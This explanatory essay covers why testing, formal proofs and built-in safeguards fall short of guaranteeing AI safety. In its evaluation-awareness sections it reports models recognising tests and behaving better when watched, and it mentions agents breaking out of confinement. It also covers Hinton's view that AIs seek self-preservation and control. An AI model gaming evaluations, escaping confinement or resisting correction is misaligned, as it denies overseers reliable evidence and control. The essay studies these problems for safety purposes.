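### Why more testing runs out

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to see one failure in a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take about 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and a single failure would be little evidence of the true rate.

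Software improves as testers find and fix its faults, but the common faults show up early, and each later one takes longer to find. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini present for a military-style command and control system, the estimated time between failures rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to six experimental programs and extended it to the reliability that aircraft need. For one program, they estimated that finding the last bug that had to be fixed would by itself take about 340,000 years.

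Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run fast. If a program handles one input a day in use and a tester can check one every tenth of a second, the testing time falls from over a million years to about 16 months. Some AI tasks fit this exception. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheap computing had made much longer test runs possible. But they add that other doubts then limit what testing can show, such as whether the testers can trust their equipment and their method of telling right answers from wrong ones.

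It is harder to judge whether an AI agent has acted wrongly than whether an autopilot has. If the laboratory's checkers catch only 80% of harmful acts, 30,000 apparently clean tasks support a slightly weaker claim, that the rate of harmful acts is below one in 8,000 rather than one in 10,000. But if the checkers never catch a certain kind of harmful act, such as the hidden software flaw that ended up in a hospital, then no number of clean results is evidence about how often it happens. The scoring method can also change the result a lot. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) reworded harmful requests to see whether 35 models would comply more or less often. Only 1 of 140 comparisons showed a significant effect when they scored the answers by keyword, but 21 did when a language model did the scoring.

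### Where AI breaks the assumptions

The rule of three assumes independent trials, and AI testers usually have fewer of those than test questions. They tend to write a few hundred scenarios and vary the names and details. If the agent's behaviour depends only on the scenario, 300 scenarios with 100 variants each amount to 300 trials, and the rule's limit on the failure rate is one in 100 instead of one in 10,000. Failures are also dependent after release, since every copy of a model has the same flaws and a situation that makes one copy fail will probably make the others fail too.

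Safeguards can also fail together. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider a system that runs several versions of a program, each written by a separate team, so that if one fails another can cover for it. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a tester could run the system for 100 years and most likely never see a joint failure. In an experiment they describe, by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance, which suggests that such dependence is common.

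The trials must also resemble the real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to use a figure measured in one environment to calculate the figure for another. If the laboratory tests its agent with six trusted employees and then opens the cluster to forty visitors, the failure rate measured in the tests may be far too low.

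Littlewood and Strigini point out that a software repair can introduce a new fault, possibly a much worse one, and that the only way to gain confidence in the repair is another long run without failure. Retraining a model is a far less controlled change than editing a line of code, so a developer who retrains every few months has to rebuild that confidence almost from the beginning each time.

Adversaries are a more serious problem because they look for the failures. Suppose a filter blocks 9,999 out of 10,000 attempts to get weapon designs from a chatbot. Someone who tries 30,000 different wordings has about a 95% chance of getting through, by the same arithmetic that gave the rule of three. Real attackers do better because they learn from each refusal, and they can also share whatever works.

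### Systems that recognise a test

A modern AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness."

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They assembled 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where a record came from. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

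Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted. The question may also suggest the idea of a test, and the answers may not be honest. The real-use records came from public collections, which may differ from a company's own traffic. Part of the skill may also be recognizing style, since the identity of the model that wrote a real-use record explained about 11% of the variation in the answers.

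Some models write, without being asked, that they may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate of such remarks from Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over its training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found a similar rise, with successive versions in OpenAI's o3 line reasoning more and more about the test or its grader. Those versions still rarely recognised a test of their preferences and then knowingly answered against the grader's stated wishes. GPT-5.5, a later model, did so much more often, but only when the prompt was presented in one particular way. By contrast, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very few voiced suspicions in its tests, though that count is a minimum because a model can recognise a test without writing about it.

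*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside organisation declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned, because its outputs so often showed awareness of being tested that the results would have been unreliable.

Recognising a test matters for safety only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* reports that when Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress its voiced awareness of being tested, the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave in situations designed to tempt it. This suggests that ordinary tests had made the model look safer than it was. Nayan and colleagues found effects in both directions in smaller open models. Telling models that a grader would assess their answers cut average compliance with harmful requests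 from 18% to 13%, but telling them that the situation was real cut it to 12%. Calling a request hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points. A model that thinks nothing is at stake may therefore look more dangerous in a test than it would be in use. Nayan and colleagues also found that a model's skill at detecting tests did not reliably predict most of their other measures, so a high detection score does not show that a model is gaming its tests.

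The arithmetic is harder to trust if the agent can recognise tests. If it recognised 80% of 30,000 test tasks and behaved well on them for that reason, only the other 6,000 would count, and the limit on its failure rate would rise from one in 10,000 to one in 2,000. The laboratory wouldn't know which 6,000 these were, and they would probably be the tasks that looked least like tests, so they wouldn't be a fair sample. If the agent recognised every test, running more of the same tests would add no evidence.

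### Learning from crashes

Commercial flying became extremely safe without anyone proving in advance that it would be. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak puts the rate at about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. To establish that rate for a new airliner by testing alone, its maker would need about 48 million test flights without a fatal accident, and no maker does this. Littlewood and Strigini quote an aviation standard whose drafters had concluded that no available method could estimate the chance of software errors with enough confidence. The drafters required good engineering practice instead.

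The aviation industry had time and a record of its failures. Aircraft crashed, investigators looked for the causes, and manufacturers and airlines made changes. By Barak's account, deaths per kilometre travelled took 50 years to fall about a hundredfold. This fits Littlewood and Strigini's view that even a maker who achieved very high reliability would not know it until the product had been in use for a very long time.

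AI developers can learn from many failures in the same way. When a chatbot gives bad medical advice or an agent deletes a database, somebody can find out why and fix it. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI strengthened the confinement that had failed. But Barak thinks AI is harder than aviation because it is changing much faster, as if transport had gone from bicycles to spaceships in a decade. He also thinks a general system has no equivalent of "landed safely", since it can go wrong in as many ways as people can.

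Investigators can learn from a crash because nearly everyone else is still alive and free to act on what they find. But if an AI system escaped human control for good, developers might not get the chance to build a corrected version. They would have to learn beforehand from smaller failures, near misses and weaker models, and hope that the lessons carry over.

There is a reasonable case that many safety methods that work on current models will work on later ones. Barak expects future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of current ones, so that developers can try out safety methods now. Littlewood and Strigini describe how engineers build trust in non-software products by changing little from one generation to the next and leaving each in service long enough to collect a convincing record. AI companies could do more of this. But weaker models lack the abilities that would make a loss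 of control possible, and if newer models are better at recognising tests, developers may wrongly conclude that a method that worked on the last generation also works on the next. Confinement also limits what testing can show, because the more securely a laboratory confines an agent to keep a test failure from spreading, the less the test resembles the use it is supposed to predict.

Learning from failure can work well for accidents and much misuse. It works for an irreversible loss of control only to the extent that smaller failures resemble it, and no safe test can confirm that they do.

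### What tests do well

One failure is enough to refute an absolute claim, as the July breakout at OpenAI showed. If a developer says "this can't happen", a good tester may be able to disprove it in an afternoon.

Tests are also good at ranking safeguards. Suppose the laboratory tries the same 10,000 attacks on two filters, and 400 get through one while 40 through the other. The laboratory can't predict from these results how often real attackers will succeed, but it has strong evidence about which filter to use against attacks of that kind. Such a comparison is useful even when the test is somewhat unrealistic, as long as it is unrealistic in the same way for both filters.

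Tests can support modest, bounded claims, including claims that a system lacks the ability to cause a particular harm. Under British nuclear power guidelines in the early 1990s, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Plant designers who needed more safety than that had to get it from separate protections. Littlewood and Strigini later objected to treating such figures as a universal limit, since the limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it.

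The invented laboratory could follow the British example and test its agent on independent tasks. If the agent completed about 3,000 without a serious error, that would support the claim that it makes such an error less than once in 1,000 tasks of that kind. That may be reliable enough if a person checks every result before anyone relies on it and the worst likely error would waste a day's work.

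## Can a mathematical proof supply the guarantee?

A system that has passed 30,000 tests could still fail on the next task. A mathematical proof can cover every case, including those nobody has tried. Mathematicians can prove that there is no largest prime number, for example, without checking every number. Some AI researchers therefore want developers to prove mathematically that their systems are safe.

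### The case for proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make the strongest version of this case. They start from the point that no AI system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something that is provably impossible. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk on the same proposal, Tegmark (2023) describes the aim as making harm impossible "according to the laws of physics".

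Tegmark and Omohundro argue that people could trust a proof about a complex system, even though it might run to millions of lines, because proofs are hard to find but easy to check. A checking program confirms that each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. For Metamath, a language for formal proofs, such a program takes about 300 lines of code. People would have to understand only the checker and the statement being proved. An untrustworthy AI could write the proof, because the checker would reject an invalid one.

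Chips, drones and DNA synthesisers would then enforce the rules by carrying out a request only if it came with a valid proof of safety. A terrorist group that wanted to use AI to design and release a virus would be blocked at every stage, from the design software to the drones.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that nothing weaker than a proof is enough. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, under which a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every situation consistent with them. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of its safety exists, some sequence of events must make it unsafe, and a powerful adversary may find that sequence. This argument works for a computer that the axioms describe completely. But no description of the world outside the computer is complete, and even for the computer itself, a proof may be too long for anyone to find.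 Failing to find a proof is therefore a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that there is a flaw.

They admit that parts of their plan don't exist yet. They consider neural networks too messy to verify, so they hope that other software will extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Tegmark describes a demonstration of this, which he calls a toy example. A small network learned to add binary numbers, an automated method turned what it had learned into a short program, and the researchers proved that the program adds any two numbers correctly.

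### A tank, a valve and a proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio, Tegmark, Omohundro and others, 2024) gives the idea a more general form. In the paper's terms, a system is "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable. A verifier establishes that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

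Suppose an AI controller operates the inlet valve of a gas tank that must never go above 10 bar of pressure. The controller is a neural network, and nobody understands its inner workings. The world model consists of four assumptions:

- The pressure starts at or below 10 bar.
- A gauge reads the pressure once a second, with an error of at most 0.1 bar, and the valve obeys its commands at once.
- While the valve is open, the pressure rises by at most 0.2 bar a second.
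- While the valve is closed, the pressure does not rise.

The specification requires that the pressure never exceed 10 bar. The verifier checks each command before it reaches the valve and lets the valve open only when the gauge reads below 9.6 bar. Otherwise, the valve stays closed until the next reading.

The proof goes one second at a time. Suppose the pressure is at or below 10 bar when the gauge takes a reading. If the valve stays closed, the pressure doesn't rise, so it is still at or below 10 bar a second later. If the valve opens, the gauge must have read below 9.6, so the true pressure was below 9.7, and a second later it is below 9.9. Either way, the pressure stays within the limit until the next reading, when the same reasoning applies, so it stays within the limit forever.

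The proof assumes nothing about the neural network, which could be stupid or even malicious. Dalrymple and colleagues stress that the AI can remain a black box as long as something trustworthy checks its outputs. No amount of testing could establish as much about every future second.

But the engineers have proved only that the pressure never exceeds 10 bar if the gauge, the valve and the gas behave as the world model describes. If dirt makes the gauge read 0.5 bar too low, the pressure can reach almost 10.3 bar. A chemical reaction in the tank could produce gas while the valve is closed. The specification could also be wrong. A corroded tank might burst at 8 bar and kill someone even though the controller kept the pressure within the limit. None of these would be a mistake in the proof. A machine-checked proof makes errors of calculation very unlikely, but leaves errors in the theory and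 the model as likely as before.

### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that someone who offers a proof relative to a world model still has to convince people that the model matches the world. In his view, that person has just "moved [the problem] around a bit". He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. He also thinks that even a small language model, with a few billion numerical settings, is far too large for verification tools to handle.

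Formally verified systems in use today can still fail in ways their proofs don't cover. Engineers formally checked the software on the craft that landed NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, which let them rule out certain bugs in the code but not a short circuit, a faulty transistor or a bad landing. Attackers have also broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. A buyer of a "provably safe" machine would also need to check that it is the machine the proof describes. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack in which a hidden component on a chip slowly charges up until it opens a back door.

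*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who says that a safety proof based on current physics could lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues would therefore also require the system to stay within conditions where today's physics is known to be accurate. They concede that even perfect physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws.

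DNA synthesis is the most disputed example. Tegmark and Omohundro want synthesis machines to require a proof of safety before they operate. Hatfield-Dodds says that if this means proving the DNA harmless to people, it would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose the narrower goal of a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Engineers might well prove that a machine refuses every sequence on a list, but the proof would not show that the list is complete. If the machine instead made only permitted sequences, its safety would still depend on the judgment of the people who approved them.

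Dalrymple and colleagues have several replies. One is that a guarantee need not be a proof of zero risk. A reliable upper bound on the probability of failure counts too, and on their scale of verifiers from 0 to 10 it ranks at level 9, the same as a proof that the probability is zero relative to the world model. The guarantee can therefore allow for doubt about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe over n steps in the model will be safe in the real world with probability at least

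(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose the chance that the model of the tank is wrong, ε, is one in a million each second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the guarantee for a day is about 92%. Over a year it falls to practically zero. The tank may well survive the year, but the proof no longer gives any assurance that it will. To guarantee 99.9% over a year, the engineers would need ε to be about one in 30 billion. If their only evidence were a record of trouble-free running, the rule of three would require about 3,000 years of it. They will have better evidence than that, but it will come from physics and from other tanks rather than from the proof.

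A world model can also be reliable without being precise. The tank's model gives only an upper limit on how fast the pressure can rise, not a prediction of the pressure. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people in the same way, by listing everything a person might do and requiring the system to be safe in each case. This works if the list can be complete and short. If it includes everything an employee might do after talking to a persuasive AI, hardly any conversation will count as safe, and if it leaves something out, the guarantee won't cover that case.

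They also propose monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simple backup if the world model starts to look wrong. In the tank, a rise in pressure while the valve is closed would reveal the chemical reaction, and the backup could release some gas. But a monitor that relied on the same dirty gauge as the controller wouldn't detect the gauge's error. The engineers would need a second gauge that doesn't fail in the same way.

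The most general reply from Dalrymple and colleagues is that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. For the tank, this is a good answer to Hatfield-Dodds. The proof still depends on four assumptions, but they are written down and an inspector can test them. The answer is weaker for a chatbot, because the proof would depend on a definition of "harmful" advice that nobody knows how to write. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that such advice is hard to define, because whether it does harm depends on countless facts about the person who follows it. They also warn that a rough substitute for "harm" may fail once a capable system searches for ways to satisfy it.

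A more ambitious argument for such proofs is that an AI dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably must have an accurate model of the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But people may not be able to interpret the AI's model. A safety proof also has to cover every route an attacker could use, while the attacker needs to understand only one that works.

### What AI-written proofs change

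Proofs used to take a great deal of work. Tegmark and Omohundro describe the "gargantuan effort" people put into building seL4, a small operating-system core, and proving its properties. They expected AI to take over this work, and the early figures they cite were encouraging. An OpenAI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in a Metamath collection in 2020, and a Meta system reached 82.6% in 2022.

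The UK's Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple launched at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), now relies on the same trend. ARIA (2025) reports that the programme abandoned the selection process for one of its technical areas and widened another. It had aimed for assurance about the computer control of physical machinery, a larger version of the tank problem. It now aims to build a toolkit for mathematical assurance in many fields, including software and hardware verification. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the change to the rapid advance of frontier AI and says that the programme will demonstrate the toolkit in cybersecurity. Dalrymple has become a technical adviser.

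ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* sets out the goal of having fleets of AI agents produce formally verified software and other products at unprecedented speed and scale. This remains a goal, and ARIA has invited projects to test whether AI can make this kind of cyber defence practical at scale, so it evidently regards the question as open.

Making proofs easier to produce helps with the verifier more than with the specification or the world model. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro thought the hardest steps were writing the code and proving that it met its specification, and they wanted people to keep control of the specification. If AI agents can do both hard steps, the specification and the world model become the most likely places for a mistake. A checker will accept a valid proof that code meets its specification even if the specification is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest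 that AI could help with this too, by looking for cases where two proposed specifications give different answers, which people could then judge.

Computer security suits this work because the specification can be short and fairly easy to state, such as that nobody may log in without a valid password. The invented laboratory could use verified software to close the 2% gap in its network block, with a separate check that the hardware and cabling were as described. This wouldn't change the other routes, which carry most of the remaining risk. Hatfield-Dodds wants this kind of verification in the field's portfolio, but he doesn't accept it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

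### Theorems that rule out a perfect checker

Other researchers have used proof to argue the opposite, that nobody can ever guarantee the safety of an advanced AI. Their arguments draw on the halting problem, which Alan Turing studied in 1936. The problem is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

Suppose a checker could always tell correctly whether a program will eventually stop. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite, running forever if the result is that it will stop, and stopping otherwise. The checker would be wrong about this program, so no checker can be right about every program.

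In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from stopping to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, such as accepting exactly one password. For any such property, no general procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has it.

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the halting problem to harm. For any program, one can write a second program that runs the first in isolation and then does something harmful. The second program does harm if, and only if, the first one stops. A perfect detector of harm could therefore determine whether any program will stop, which is impossible. They then assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program at all, on inputs as complex as the state of the world, and conclude that nobody can compute how to contain it.

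Much depends on the theorem's definition of containment, which requires the controller to stop the machine whenever there is reason to predict harm and to let it act otherwise. The tank's verifier would not meet this definition, because it keeps the valve closed at 9.65 bar, when opening it for a second would be harmless. It is safe because it blocks some harmless actions along with the harmful ones. The theorem rules out a controller that correctly classifies every program as harmful or harmless, but not one that blocks anything it can't prove safe.

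Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) argues in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that although no procedure can judge every program, engineers want to judge particular programs, which they can write to be easy to check. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then ends is perfectly predictable. Similarly, mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though they have no method that settles every mathematical statement.

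Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but they think a machine that could help with epidemics, poverty or climate change couldn't be restricted in this way. CSER answers that a machine doesn't need to run arbitrary programs to help with these problems, and that developers could build an AI that doesn't run them. It grants that the consequences of a complex program may still be very hard to predict in practice.

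The laboratory's research agent is a harder case than the train timetable because it writes new programs and runs them. The laboratory could require a proof that each program stays within certain limits, and refuse to run any program without one. It would lose some harmless and useful programs that way, but the halting problem doesn't determine how many, which is a practical question.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at once, under their definitions of these terms. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is an AGI if it has at least some chance of solving every problem that a person can provably solve.

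In the simplest version of the proof, a program asks the AI whether that same program always stops. If the AI says that it does, the program runs forever. Otherwise, the program stops at once. A safe AI can't say that the program stops, because saying so would make the claim false. It can't say that the program runs forever either, because the program would then stop. So it answers "don't know", and the program stops. People who trust the AI can follow this reasoning and prove that the program stops, which the AI can't do. Training a new version of the AI on this puzzle doesn't help, because a similar puzzle can be written about the new version.

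A person can fall into the same trap. If Ann is asked whether her next word will be "no", she will be wrong whether she answers "yes" or "no". Everyone else can see what she should have said, and nobody thinks she is less intelligent for it. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that people reason better than AI in general, and they accept that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

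The paper shows that the obstacle remains even if a system can give probabilities instead of definite answers, and even if those probabilities can be off by as much as 0.25. It also finds that on certain problems with a time limit, a safe and trusted system needs almost all the allotted time to reach an answer that a person can prove in a few lines. But the paper's definition of "safe" has little to do with harm, so an AI that gave accurate instructions for making a nerve agent would count as safe. Its definition of AGI would also exclude an AI that cured diseases but failed at one puzzle about itself.

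So both kinds of theorem hold only relative to their definitions. Someone who says mathematics has shown that the laboratory's agent can't be contained makes the same mistake as someone who says a proof about its firewall has shown that the agent is harmless.

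## What do safeguards built into the design leave open?

Developers who can't prove that a finished AI system is safe could try to design it so that there is less to prove. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, have each proposed a way to do this. LeCun would give a system rules it cannot break, Hinton would make it care about people, and Bengio would build it without goals. Other researchers have studied machines that let people switch them off, and AI companies already rely on isolating systems when they test them for dangerous abilities.

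### Guardrails a system must obey

LeCun claims that his design, which he calls objective-driven AI, would be "safe by construction". He made the claim in July 2025, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, in a conversation with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, take their objective from the user's prompt, which LeCun considers a very weak way to specify one. His system would have an explicit objective and could do nothing except pursue it within its guardrails.

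LeCun (2024) describes how this would work in *Objective-Driven AI*. The system forms a summary of its surroundings, and a world model learned from video and other sensory data predicts how a sequence of actions would change them. A task objective then measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal, while fixed guardrail objectives measure how dangerous it is. The system looks for the actions with the lowest total score. The guardrails apply to every step of a plan and at every level of detail, so a system planning a trip from New York to Paris would check the taxi ride for danger as well as the flight.

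A robot carrying a knife across a kitchen might have two routes. The direct route passes close to a child and has a task cost of 2 and a guardrail cost of 5. The detour has a task cost of 9 and no guardrail cost. The robot takes the direct route because its total cost is 7 rather than 9. Its designers could raise the penalty to 500, or forbid any plan with a guardrail cost above zero. Only a strict limit rules out this kind of trade. LeCun's 2024 slides describe adding up costs, while his 2025 remarks describe limits that the system has to respect. But almost every plan carries some small chance of harm, so someone still has to decide how much risk a strict limit should allow.

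The design mainly targets accidents and loss of control. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists some of LeCun's example guardrails, including simple rules such as "Don't run people over" and two broad ones, subservience to humans and empathy. Subservience does little against misuse, because the human giving the orders may be the criminal. Empathy might make the system refuse, but then it would no longer be subservient, so somebody has to decide which guardrail takes priority.

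Engineers can write down a speed limit for a robot arm, but nobody knows how to write empathy as a formula. Developers would probably have to train an empathy guardrail on examples, perhaps by asking people to rate how happy the humans in thousands of video clips seem. They could then freeze the trained guardrail, but it would still only approximate what the raters meant, and it might give a very high score to a system that kept everyone drugged and smiling.

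Even the simple rules depend on learned parts. "Don't run people over" works only if the system recognises people and predicts where they will step. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun explains that a world model should leave out details it can't predict. This makes sense for the texture of a carpet, but a child about to run out from behind a van is both hard to predict and very important, and a guardrail can respond only to what remains in the model's summary of the scene. If the world model keeps learning after its designers have frozen the guardrails, its summaries may also come to mean something different from what the guardrails were designed to use.

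Planning makes these errors more dangerous because the planner searches for plans with low scores. If a guardrail wrongly approves one dangerous plan in 10,000 and the planner considers a million dangerous plans, about 100 will pass. Some of them will be quick and use few resources, since ignoring a danger often saves time, and the planner will tend to choose those. The guardrail's error rate on ordinary plans is therefore a poor guide to whether it has wrongly approved the plan the system carries out.

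LeCun argues that small chances of error compound in language models, just as they reduced the gas tank's guarantee to almost nothing over a year. If each word had a 0.1% chance of taking an answer off course, a 1,000-word answer would have about a 37% chance of staying correct. This assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one. On the same assumptions, a world model that misses a hazard in 0.1% of steps would do no better over a 1,000-step plan. A system that checks its surroundings and replans after every step would do better, but so would a language model that checks its own work.

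LeCun admits that designing or training the guardrails is "not a solved problem", though he thinks people can solve it. He thinks an AI system is about as likely to do something dangerous to people as the next jetliner someone boards is to blow up, and that jetliners are this safe because engineers have refined them for decades. He expects AI to develop gradually too, starting with systems about as clever as a rat or a cat, which would give people time to make them safe.

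That could turn out to be right, but the comparison is weak evidence for his design, because objective-driven AI at human level has no record like aviation's. If the guardrails need decades of refinement, calling the early versions safe "by construction" also overstates their safety. Thompson objected that aviation is one of the most heavily regulated industries in the world. LeCun replied that AI for medical diagnosis or driving also needs careful testing and government approval, and that chatbots don't because their risk of major harm is small. He added that not much bad had happened because of language models. A year later, agents built on language models broke into real companies during tests. Those agents didn't use LeCun's design, so the break-ins aren't evidence against it, but they show that a couple of years without much harm can establish little about later risk.

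### Maternal instincts

Hinton made his proposal at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports his reasoning. He expects any smart AI agent to develop two subgoals very quickly, to stay alive and to get more control. He thinks people should make such a system want to protect them instead of trying to dominate it. The only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

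According to The Decoder, LeCun called Hinton's proposal a simplified version of his own idea. But LeCun's guardrails limit what a system may do in pursuit of a goal that people give it. He expects people to direct AI systems cleverer than themselves much as a professor directs research assistants, and says in his conversation with Manyika that "we will still be their boss". The instinct Hinton proposes would be one of the system's own goals, and it would have to keep working when people were no longer in charge.

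An instinct to care about people has one advantage over a rule. As Hinton argues, a system with this instinct has a reason to keep it, because losing it would put people in danger. But the system would have the same reason to keep an instinct that developers had got slightly wrong. For example, a system that wanted people to be safe above all else might refuse to let anyone make it more tolerant of mountain climbing.

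Hinton also says only that "most of them" would want to keep the instinct. If 99% of 1,000 superintelligent systems kept it, ten would not, and people's safety might then depend on whether the other 990 could stop those ten. He doesn't claim that the danger would be gone, and two months earlier he had put the chance that AI displaces and wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%.

The proposal assumes that developers can train such an instinct into a machine, but the remarks Rogelberg quotes contain no method for doing so. It also relies heavily on the comparison with mothers. A baby can get its mother to feed it, but it doesn't choose where the family lives. Mothers overrule their children for their own good, and many would put their own child ahead of someone else's. So even if the training worked, people might survive without having much say in their future, and the system might not care about everyone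 equally. A developer who wanted a weapon could also leave the instinct out.

### A predictor with no goals

Bengio thinks the danger comes from agency, the ability to pursue goals by acting on the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own, and describes it as "trustworthy and safe by design". A doctor could ask it how likely a new drug is to damage the liver. It would give a probability and its reasons, and would have no preference about what the doctor did next.

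In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that today's models can pick up goals in two ways, and describe a way to avoid both. Models learn to imitate human writing, and may learn human drives such as self-preservation in the process. Developers then reward them for answers that human raters like, which favours answers that influence people.

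First, software would relabel most of the training text as records of what somebody said. If a blogger claims that a vaccine causes seizures, the software would record that the blogger wrote this on a certain date. The claim that the vaccine causes seizures would be a separate statement. The Predictor, the central part of the system, would estimate the probability of that statement from all the evidence, allowing for the chance that the blogger was lying or mistaken. If a robot in a novel begs not to be switched off, the Predictor would treat this as evidence about novels, not as an example to copy. Second, the Predictor would learn from a fixed set of data, and nobody would reward it for what happened after people read its answers.

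The Predictor could also check other AI systems. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor forecasts the consequences, and other software lets the agent go ahead only if the forecast is within preset limits. Scientist AI is therefore supposed to prevent loss of control over itself and to catch accidents involving other systems and some misuse of them.

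Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it would raise the risk of a chosen harm by more than a set amount, even with a guardrail that withholds risky answers. In simplified notation:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

When all possible Predictors are sorted into groups that fit the training objective about equally well, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000 (invented figures), the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

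They expect R to be tiny because a harmful plan would need many false reassurances that fit together. If a plan needed 20 of them, and random errors produced each one 1% of the time, the chance of all 20 would be 1 in 10⁴⁰. That calculation assumes the errors are independent, but a single false belief, such as that a certain virus can't infect people, could produce all 20. The theorem measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the same data, so it doesn't cover this case if the data support the false belief.

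They expect C to be small because training never rewards a Predictor for its effects on the world, and so does not directly push it toward dangerous ones. This is plausible, but nobody has measured C or R for a working system. Bengio and colleagues say their formal condition on training is hard to test from outside, and they specify what the relabelling software must achieve but do not provide a finished version. As with the collider reports, most of the risk probably lies in the chance that the assumptions fail.

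Designers also have to define the harm the guardrail should look for. Bengio and colleagues call this very difficult, and they think a definition that could withstand a powerful system's search for loopholes would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human interests. They argue that their definition can be imperfect because it is used only in the guardrail and the safety analysis, not to train the Predictor. The guardrail also treats silence as the safe choice, although silence could kill someone when a hospital needs a dose within the next minute. Bengio and colleagues accept that such cases need a separate analysis.

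LeCun's work suggests a different objection, that a system without an objective can't do much of what people want from AI. In his account of planning, a person specifies a target and the system searches for actions that will reach it. Running a factory or booking a flight requires this kind of planning, and a list of probabilities is only a start. Bengio and colleagues answer that science, at least, can do without agents. Their system would consider several theories and suggest the experiments most likely to distinguish between them, which people would then carry out. For tasks that do need an agent, the 2026 version puts the agency into separate code that people can inspect, and the Predictor checks what the code proposes. This division of labour is reasonable, but in proposing it Bengio and colleagues concede part of LeCun's point. Companies that want an AI worker will add an objective,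 and the safety argument for the Predictor does not extend to the agent they build.

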